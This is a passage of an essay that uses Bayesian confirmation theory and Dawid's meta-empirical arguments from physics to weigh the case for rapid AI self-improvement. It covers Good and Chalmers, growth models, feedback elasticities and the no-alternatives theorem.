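# How Much Credence Arguments for Rapid AI Self-Improvement Deserve Before They Are Tested

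## Background: trusting a theory before it can be tested

Scientists sometimes trust a theory for decades before anyone can test it. The Higgs boson is a well-known recent case. This particle is part of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their masses. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detected it in 2012, but physicists had been "quite sure" since the 1980s that some such particle existed, according to *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Stockholm University's interview with the philosopher of science Richard Dawid. They were confident because their well-tested theory could not explain the masses without the Higgs mechanism, and they knew of no other explanation.

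Dawid asks when confidence of this kind is reasonable. The same question applies to the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do AI research will set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calls this belief widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Nobody has observed such an explosion. If physicists were right to trust the Higgs mechanism before 2012, could similar reasoning justify confidence here?

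The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make." In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if humans build a machine better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

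Writers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, but they define it differently. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes two versions from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, while in the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the maximalist sense and adds that AI has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

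### Credence and confirmation

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule states how a credence should change when new evidence comes in. Let P(T) be the credence in a theory T beforehand, P(E|T) the probability of the evidence E if the theory is right, and P(E|not T) its probability if the theory is wrong. The new credence is then

P(T|E) = P(E|T) × P(T) / [P(E|T) × P(T) + P(E|not T) × P(not T)]

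Suppose a physicist gives a theory a credence of 0.2. The theory implies that an experiment will find a certain particle, and the physicist thinks the experiment would have a 0.25 chance of finding it even if the theory were wrong. If the experiment finds the particle, the physicist's new credence is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), which is 0.5.

Philosophers who work with Bayes' rule say that the discovery has confirmed the theory. By confirmation they mean any rise in a hypothesis's probability because of evidence, however small, so a confirmed theory may be far from proven. If the particle had a 0.95 chance of turning up even if the theory were false, the same discovery would raise the physicist's probability for the theory only from 0.2 to about 0.21. Dawid (2017) points out in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that a successful test eliminates the rival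 theories that predicted something else. How strongly a success confirms a theory therefore depends on its rivals, including those that nobody has thought of.

### Viability and unconceived alternatives

Dawid prefers to ask whether a theory is viable rather than whether it is true. A theory is viable if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect within a stated range of conditions, such as particle collisions up to a certain energy. He prefers this question partly because some of the most successful theories in physics are, strictly speaking, inconsistent. That suggests giving their truth a probability of zero, which updating by Bayes' rule can never raise. Asking about viability avoids this problem, but viability is a narrower claim than truth. A model of AI progress might be viable for as long as humans choose the research directions and fail once they stop.

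A theory's past success does not guarantee its viability, because several theories can fit the available data but disagree about future data. This problem is called underdetermination. For example, an exponential curve keeps steepening while an S-curve eventually flattens out, but early data can fit both almost equally well. Anthropic concedes that the exponential trends in its own data on AI may turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

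An unconceived alternative is a theory that nobody has thought of but that would fit the data as well as the known theory does. Suppose that ten theories fit the data, only one of them is viable, and scientists have thought of just one of the ten. If nothing favours the one they found, it deserves a credence of about 0.1, although to them it looks like the only candidate. If there were no others to find, it would deserve a credence close to 1. The scientists can't tell from their data which situation they are in, because any undiscovered theories would fit those data just as well.

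Dawid argues that scientists face this problem even when they have data. His example in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference, is the accelerating universe. In the late 1990s, two groups measured the light of distant exploding stars, called supernovae, and their results suggested that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The measurements were not in doubt, but physicists took several more years to agree on what they meant, while they worked through other possible explanations. Agreement also required a step from "no convincing alternative is in sight" to "no alternative exists". Dawid reasons that if this step can support a theory there, nobody can reject it on principle where tests are missing. The parallel is imperfect, because the astronomers also had a growing amount of data to help them rule out rival explanations.

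### The dispute over string theory

Dawid developed these ideas because of a dispute among physicists about string theory. The theory treats elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, in the hope of uniting quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. As the philosopher Nick Huggett explains in a 2014 review of Dawid's *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, no puzzling experimental result prompted the search for a unified theory, and the processes that would test one typically occur at energies far beyond what experiments can reach.

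Dawid recalls in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that string theorists in the 1990s confidently presented their theory as a decisive breakthrough, despite the lack of tests. In the early 2000s, physicists from rival programmes responded by arguing that every theory of quantum gravity was mere speculation without tests. Huggett cites two very different explanations for the string theorists' confidence. Brian Greene attributes it to the beauty of the mathematics, and Lee Smolin attributes it to groupthink.

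Dawid offered another account in the 2013 book that Huggett reviewed. He argued that string theorists were relying on observations about how research had gone, and that such observations can give a theory real support even though the theory does not predict them. He first called this non-empirical confirmation, but the newer name is meta-empirical confirmation. It comes in three forms. In the no-alternatives argument, a long, failed search for rival theories is a reason for higher credence in the one theory known. In the argument from unexpected explanatory coherence, the support comes from discovering that a theory solves problems its inventors did not build it for. In the meta-inductive argument, the success of similar past theories is a reason to think a new one is likely to succeed.

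Defenders of string theory quickly took up Dawid's book. Peter Woit, a critic of string theory, describes in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* how the string theorist David Gross told a conference that colleagues should read it to learn how to defend their work as science. But the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014) warned in *Nature* that theoretical physics might become a no-man's-land between mathematics, physics and philosophy. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* reports that they were reacting in part to Dawid, and that they accused string theorists and believers in a multiverse of "moving the goalposts".

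According to Dawid, string theorists have since become more careful in public, and often defend their theory as worth pursuing without claiming that it is probably correct. A physicist may have good reasons to work on a theory, such as career prospects or the ease of developing it, that have no bearing on whether it is viable. The same distinction applies to AI. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would justify thinking hard about it, because so much is at stake. That is a good reason to pay attention, but it isn't evidence that an explosion will happen.

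### Dawid's three conditions

Dawid does not think that everything that makes an untested theory attractive deserves weight. The 2017 paper sets three conditions an argument must meet before it could substantially support a theory without a test.

First, the argument must rest on an observation about the world outside the theory. Elegance and the gut feelings of eminent physicists don't meet this condition. Nobody has a clear measure of either, and a physicist who infers that a theory is viable because it is elegant has to take the connection on faith. Dawid does accept a failed search for rival theories, which he counts as a contingent observation about the research process that the theory could not have predicted. Although the failure is a fact about scientists, it also depends partly on whether there are rivals to find. Good's argument does not meet the condition by itself, however compelling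 a reader finds it. It derives its conclusion from a definition, so any meta-empirical support would have to come from observations about how research on AI, or on the argument, has gone.

The second condition is about how the observation bears on the theory. The theory does not predict the observation, as it would in an ordinary test, so something else must connect the two. Dawid connects them with a hypothesis, Y, that few or no other theories could account for the data. If Y is true, one would expect a search for alternatives to fail, so a failed search raises the credence in Y. The known theory is more likely to be viable if Y is true, because it has little competition, so the credence in the theory also rises, though by less. All three of Dawid's arguments use Y.

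Some plausible-sounding arguments fail at this point. The philosopher Dean Rickles has suggested that a physical theory gains credibility if it leads to new mathematics. Dawid accepts that this is an observation about research but cannot find a hypothesis to serve as Y. Spaces of very many dimensions were useful to a nineteenth-century mathematician precisely because they went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

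Finally, the theory must in principle make predictions. String theory qualifies, assuming physicists will be able to derive testable consequences once they fully understand it. The requirement also makes it possible to check the method. In the Inference letter, Dawid observes that when a theory trusted on meta-empirical grounds later fails a test, trust in this way of reasoning should fall too. No such check is possible for universes that nobody could ever observe, and Dawid leaves open whether the method applies to them. Ellis, replying in the same journal, emphasized that admission and called the analysis careful and reasoned.

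The claim that AI will undergo an intelligence explosion meets this last condition more easily than string theory does, because it implies a sharp and visible acceleration in what AI systems can do. But the decisive observation would be the explosion itself. Unlike physicists, who could wait for the collider, anyone who wants to prepare for an intelligence explosion has to settle on a credence before it happens.

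### Significant and conclusive confirmation

An argument can meet all three conditions and still give a theory very little support. Dawid therefore calls confirmation significant if the evidence leads to substantial credence from a wide range of starting credences, including low ones, and conclusive if the evidence establishes the theory's viability beyond reasonable doubt.

The earlier example shows how demanding even the lower standard is. A sceptic who gives the theory a probability of 0.02, and who thinks the particle had a 0.25 chance of turning up even if the theory were false, ends at about 0.08 after the discovery. The discovery counts as confirmation, but the sceptic still thinks the theory is probably false. If the particle had only a 0.01 chance of turning up under a false theory, the sceptic would end at about 0.67.

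Dawid argues that meta-empirical arguments can significantly support a theory, but he says explicitly that they are not conclusive. He writes that nobody in any field of science has ever conclusively confirmed a theory this way, and he does not expect it to happen in physics. He compares the method to relying on testimony. A dense enough web of reliable reports can justify taking something for granted, but direct observation is still the best check.

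Dawid also doesn't think any of the three arguments is significant alone. He thinks it takes two or three of them together, and that some other theories in the field must have passed real tests. In the abstract of a seminar talk, the philosopher Tushar Menon argues that Dawid needed to show that the confirmation is more than negligible, and did not. Dawid accepts that standard, but to show that he has met it, he gives reasons why the arguments could be strong without estimating how strong they are. This cannot establish that the confirmation is more than negligible for any particular theory. Someone would have to estimate the arguments' strength case by case, for both string theory and AI.

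### Rovelli's objection

The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepts that scientists have always trusted theories ahead of the evidence, which he calls preliminary appraisal. Kepler trusted Copernicus's system before it predicted better than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone had seen the sun bend starlight. But Rovelli thinks that only empirical evidence can move a theory from "maybe" to "reliable". People entrust their lives to Newtonian mechanics every day, while no sensible person would do so on a prediction of string theory. He thinks that describing theories in terms of higher and lower credences hides this difference, which science depends on. In the Bayesian sense, he notes, seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus "confirms" that most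 Londoners are Chinese.

Rovelli's complaint about words comes from his view that scientists become attached to their ideas and pile up arguments for them. He credits the success of science to their readiness to let nature overrule those arguments. Medicine, his best example, became effective largely because doctors began to check statistically whether their remedies worked. He also doubts that the "no alternatives" argument counts for much. String theorists say their theory has no alternatives, and supporters of loop quantum gravity say the same of theirs, each group under its own assumptions. String theorists predicted a negative cosmological constant, black holes at CERN and low-energy supersymmetric particles, and all of these predictions failed. The string theorist Joe Polchinski nevertheless put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 per cent.

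Dawid replies that much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "confirmation". Philosophers of science mostly use the word for any rise in probability. Physicists often use it for what Dawid calls conclusive confirmation, so they think he is making a claim he never intended. He suggests that readers who dislike the term may use "non-empirical theory assessment" instead, provided they understand that it assesses the probability that a theory is viable. He also states that strong empirical testing remains the only path to conclusive confirmation, which Rovelli had accused him of failing to say.

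The reply answers the charge about language better than the one about attachment. The result of Bayes' rule depends on the probabilities people put into it, and a theorist who has spent a career on one idea may badly underestimate how many rivals are still undiscovered. Polchinski's 98.5 per cent looks to Rovelli like an error of this kind. Dawid proposes to learn how reliable meta-empirical reasoning is by looking at what happened when experimenters tested theories that scientists had trusted on such grounds. In physics, those tests found the Higgs boson but not the predicted supersymmetric particles.

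## The argument for rapid AI self-improvement, step by step

The prediction of an intelligence explosion combines three claims, and each needs more support than the one before it.

The feedback claim is that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A single case of AI speeding up some AI research would establish it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. The claim does little to set AI apart, since most technologies arguably feed back into their own development in some way, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

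The acceleration claim is that the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up even if computing power and human labour don't grow. Improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the claim also requires each improvement in AI to speed up the search for further ones by more than enough to make up for this.

The explosion claim is that this acceleration takes AI from about human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. For that to happen, the acceleration has to continue over a wide range of ability, be fast in calendar time, and apply to abilities in general, not just those useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. The explosion claim does not require that, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects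 it to happen.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

Good's 1965 argument goes from feedback to explosion in one sentence. Chalmers broke it into premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

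1. The equivalence premise: before long, there will be AI.
2. The extension premise: soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. The amplification premise: soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than the explosion claim, although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last step. Each premise also assumes the absence of "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the AI systems themselves, will not want to build the next generation.

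Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. One reason was that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and any beings who asked how likely it was to evolve would still find that it had evolved in their own case.

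Whether the extension premise is true depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate simulation of a human brain would still be only as intelligent as a human. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

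Chalmers supports the amplification premise by constructing a sequence of AI systems. The first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, which he takes as the minimum step. If every generation can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least this step, enough generations will lead to AI++. For example, if each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough.

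The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good called this step unquestionable. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than humans at designing machines, but that definition does not settle how much better its designs will be, or whether its successors can keep improving at the same rate. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the series levels off only about 21 per cent above its starting point.

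Chalmers expects better than this mainly because small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example supports his point about small differences, but it is little evidence about whether the gains would continue over dozens of generations. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system and for, say, a hundred generations. Even so, he wrote in the reply that the success of his argument "may turn largely" on the thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the thesis.

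Chalmers's reply also contains a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose people train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would eventually cause diminishing returns. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the form alone cannot justify Good's conclusion. Anyone who accepts Good's argument and rejects the parody needs a reason to think returns diminish more slowly in AI design than in teaching. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) thinks they do not, and calls the growth assumptions behind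 the argument scientifically implausible.

### The growth equation

Researchers can make the dispute over diminishing returns more precise with a standard equation for growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI technology, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the speed depends on A. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r.

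If r equals 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and percentage growth declines as A rises. If r is above 1, percentage growth increases as A rises. The acceleration claim is about percentage growth, so in this model it means that r is greater than 1 when computing power and human labour stay fixed.

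Suppose that A is 1 at the start and k is 1 per year. For r = 1 the solution is A = e^t, and for other values it is A = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)). The three cases develop as follows:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

With r = 1.2, the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at year five. The first doubling of A takes about 0.65 years, and each later doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, so A's percentage growth rate falls, although A still reaches 32 by year five.

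No physical process is likely to follow the curve to infinity. Ord compares the curve to exponential growth, which often describes a process well until something slows it, such as overcrowding in an animal population. A model with r above 1 could likewise be accurate over a large range of ability and then fail.

The three curves lead to very different futures, but they are still close together after one year. Noisy data from that year could hardly distinguish them, which is another case of underdetermination.

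The value of r also depends on the scale people use to measure A. Ord's example is computer chess. On the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, programs have improved roughly linearly over time, which corresponds to r = 0. The same progress is exponential, with r = 1, if A measures the odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength. Anyone who says AI progress is accelerating therefore has to say which measure is accelerating and why that measure matters.

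Modellers also choose the form of the equation. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A times the logarithm of A, the percentage growth rate of A rises forever, but A stays finite at every date. The acceleration claim could therefore be true even without a vertical asymptote.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in a study of how research drives economic growth:

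dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41 per cent.

The exponent β (beta) is greater than zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then with the same number of researchers, doubling A speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, whereas steady percentage growth would require progress to speed up by 100 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of AI improvements that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from a model's training data.

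If L stays fixed, Jones's equation has the same form as the growth equation, with r equal to 1 − β. This r is always below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by population growth, which keeps supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. If AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour depends on how much computing power they have and how efficiently they use it. Modellers write this as L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research and A now measures efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce without a single new chip. Replacing L with CA in Jones's equation gives

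dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, δC^λ is also a constant and takes the place of k. What remains is the growth equation, with

r = 1 + λ − β

In this formula, λ comes from the extra AI labour that each efficiency gain provides, and −β from the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. So r is greater than 1 only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2, and A rises faster and faster towards the asymptote. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, r is 0.8, and A's percentage growth rate falls.

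Comparing λ and β also offers a way to test the claim. Jones's equation implies that when technology grows at a steady rate, it grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. If efficiency has been growing faster than research effort, λ is greater than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses similar reasoning to conclude that AI software could probably sustain an acceleration. This inference assumes that what was true of human researchers will also be true of AI systems.

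Because A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, who need not be any cleverer than the first ones. Ord points out that this is not really an intelligence explosion. He regards the derivation as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but he says the intelligence explosion itself still has to be modelled.

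### Adding up the feedback paths

Jones's equation can represent only two effects of better technology on research. Cunningham and colleagues provide a more general test based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input.

They draw AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to whatever it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. In their basic version, two paths lead from today's algorithmic efficiency to the rate at which researchers find new improvements. One is direct, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find further improvements.

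The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the overall feedback is the sum of the strengths of all the paths. When outside inputs don't grow, progress accelerates if that sum is greater than 1, growth is exponential if it equals 1, and percentage growth declines if it is below 1.

Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of new improvements by 0.4 per cent. The same gain also makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.35 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. Adding the direct effect of 0.4 gives 1.1, so progress accelerates. If each 1 per cent of extra capability raised the rate by only 0.25 per cent, the core loop would have a strength of 0.5, the sum would be 0.9, and progress would slow.

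In this example, the feedback claim is true if the core loop has any strength above zero, but the acceleration claim requires a strength above 0.6. Evidence that AI helps with AI research therefore supports the acceleration claim only weakly, unless it also shows how much each further gain in capability helps. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is below the threshold for now but rising.

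Jones's equation is a special case of this test. The direct path has a strength of 1 − β. On the other path, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency provides 1 per cent more AI labour, which raises the rate of new improvements by λ per cent, so its strength is λ. The two strengths add up to 1 + λ − β, which is r.

The test becomes more complicated when several technologies improve together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

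A network can accelerate even when none of its parts could do so alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent advance in either software or chips raises the rate of improvement in that sector by 0.7 per cent and in the other by 0.4 per cent. If chips do not improve, software has a total of only 0.7 and slows down. But if both advance by 1 per cent, the rate of improvement in each rises by 1.1 per cent, and both accelerate. For networks where the sectors differ, Davidson and colleagues arrange the elasticities in a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of the feedback and again has a threshold of 1.

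In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. That result supports a broader claim than the acceleration claim, because part of the feedback comes from economic growth that pays for more research. The acceleration claim holds computing power fixed, so the feedback has to come from software, as it does in what Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls the classic scenario.

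### Why full automation is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues argue that AI progress would not necessarily take off once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. They name Good as someone who treated full automation as sufficient.

In the derivation of r, the formula L = CA leaves out human researchers, so it describes fully automated research. Even then, r can be 0.8. Automation lets the workforce grow whenever efficiency improves, which adds λ to the exponent, but it does not guarantee that λ is greater than β.

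Automation could still make progress much faster without making it accelerate. Suppose r is 0.8 and automation raises k from 1 to 10, because AI systems work faster than people or in greater numbers. A then reaches 32 in six months instead of five years, even though its percentage growth rate falls throughout. A burst of progress after automation would therefore not confirm the acceleration claim. Such a burst could still be dangerous. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year, even if the shape of the curve did not change.

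Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, and the outcome depends on how fast the remaining human share shrinks. Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

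Progress accelerates in this model only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which a 1 per cent advance in AI technology raises efficiency, and μ (mu) is the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The symbol σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is that λ is greater than β, as in the simpler model.

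Acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do more of the work they can already do, but the tasks they cannot do still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each. A laboratory could therefore report that AI does a rapidly growing share of its research and still not meet the conditions for acceleration.

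### From acceleration to explosion

Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there. Ord shows that whether growth explodes depends on how the speed of progress responds at every level of A, so measurements over a limited range cannot determine whether it will. He regards an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, total efficiency would only double. Progress might accelerate for a while, but it would stall unless AI began to help with the other process too. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. If code already uses a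 chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

Ord adds several ceilings that could stop progress at a higher level, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He criticises the assumption that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. The explosion claim does not depend on that assumption, but it does require the ceilings to be far above human level.

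The calendar time this takes depends on k as well as r. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in A takes about 7.6 years with r = 0.8, 4.6 years with r = 1 and 3.0 years with r = 1.2. For the same increase to take nine months with r = 1.2, k would have to be four times as large. A prediction of "months" therefore needs evidence about the starting pace as well as the acceleration. Chalmers expects a fast pace because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain, but Ord doubts that the time needed to develop each new generation can shrink towards zero.

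Finally, the gains have to reach abilities that people care about. Chalmers distinguishes self-amplifying capacities, such as programming ability, from capacities that matter for their own sake, such as the ability to do science. Programming ability is self-amplifying because better programmers can build systems that program better still. An explosion in it brings an explosion in scientific ability only if the two keep rising together. Chalmers calls the strength of such links a substantive open question, although he suspects that enough of them hold to make an explosion interesting.

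Cunningham and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Acceleration requires only the narrow ones. Whether the broad ones also accelerate depends on how their benefit from each efficiency gain changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the feedback paths sum to 1.1, so that algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If each 1 per cent rise in efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent, the figure for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. This is below the threshold of 1, so they would keep improving, but at a declining percentage rate.

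This could happen if AI systems learn best where a computer can check their answers. Ord doubts that current kinds of AI system would excel at tasks without a clear way to score the results, even with unlimited computing power. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as software and mathematics, than in broad ones. But they do not rule out that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would quickly improve everything else.

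## Reasoning from a failed search for alternatives, and the Higgs boson

A failed search for rival theories might justify some credence in the explosion claim before anyone can test it. Physics is a good place to check how much, because physicists trusted one theory partly for this reason and experimenters eventually tested it.

In *Assessing Scientific Theories*, the philosopher of science Hartmann (2016) gives the no-alternatives argument two premises: the search for alternatives has failed, and the theory satisfies several desirable conditions, such as fitting together with other theories. Hartmann concludes only that there is one reason in favor of the theory, not that it has no alternatives.

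### The theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search raises the credence in a theory if five assumptions hold. Their proof uses four variables:

- T means that the theory is viable. Their own term is "empirically adequate", which means consistent with past and future observations.
- Y is the number of alternatives to the theory, including those that nobody has thought of. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments.
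- D is the difficulty of the problem. It covers everything else that affects whether scientists find an alternative, such as their cleverness and their mathematical and computing resources.
- F means that scientists have not found an alternative.

The result depends on what counts as a separate theory. Dawid and colleagues treat two versions of quantum mechanics as one theory if they make the same predictions. They also ignore differences in detail, such as the exact value of a parameter, because otherwise anyone could produce a new theory by changing a number.

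Let y(k) be the probability that there are exactly k alternatives, and d(j) the probability that the problem has difficulty j. Let t(k) be the probability that the theory is viable if there are k alternatives, and f(k, j) the probability that the search fails if there are k alternatives and the difficulty is j. The five assumptions are:

1. T and F are independent once Y is known: P(T|F, Y = k) = P(T|Y = k). Someone who already knew the number of alternatives would learn nothing more about the theory from the failed search.
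2. D and Y are independent: P(D = j, Y = k) = d(j) × y(k). Knowing how hard the problem is does not help anyone guess the number of alternatives.
3. f(k, j) never rises as k rises and never falls as j rises. Extra alternatives do not make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty does not make it less likely.
4. t(k) never rises as k rises. Extra alternatives do not make it more likely that the theory is viable.
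5. For at least one pair of numbers i and k, with i smaller than k and both possible, t(i) is greater than t(k), and f(i, j) is greater than f(k, j) at some difficulty j. The number of alternatives therefore makes a real difference somewhere, both to the theory and to the search.

Dawid and colleagues defend the fourth assumption by pointing out that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory when several fit the data. Their first attempt is often fruitful but wrong, like Bohr's model of the atom. The fewer wrong theories that fit the data, the more likely scientists are to have found the right one.

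To prove the theorem, Dawid and colleagues compare P(T and F), the probability that the theory is viable and the search fails, with P(T) × P(F), which is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. If the first is larger, the failed search confirms the theory. The difference between them is a sum with one term for each pair i < k and each difficulty j:

d(j) × y(i) × y(k) × [t(i) − t(k)] × [f(i, j) − f(k, j)]

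The probabilities at the front cannot be negative. The brackets cannot be negative either, because of the fourth and third assumptions. By the fifth assumption, at least one term is greater than zero, so the sum is positive. The theory and the failed search are linked because both become more likely when there are few alternatives.

Dawid and colleagues extend the proof to answer the objection that there could be infinitely many alternatives. They assume that a failed search and a viable theory are each no more likely with infinitely many alternatives than with any finite number. The theorem then holds for anyone who is less than certain that there are infinitely many.

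The expected number of alternatives can be infinite even if the actual number is certain to be finite. Someone could be 99 per cent sure that there are at most ten and still have an infinite expectation, if the remaining 1 per cent is spread over larger numbers whose probabilities decline slowly enough. Evidence can make that expectation finite if the probability of the evidence falls quickly enough as the number of alternatives, k, grows. Falling in proportion to 1/k is quick enough. Dawid and colleagues also prove that no evidence can turn a finite expectation into an infinite one.

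### A worked example

Suppose a theory has either no alternatives, with probability 0.3, or five, with probability 0.7. If it has none, it is viable with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for the possibility that one of the constraints is mistaken, so that the right theory lies outside the area that anyone is searching. If it has five alternatives, it is viable with probability 0.17, or about one in six. Before the search, the credence in the theory is

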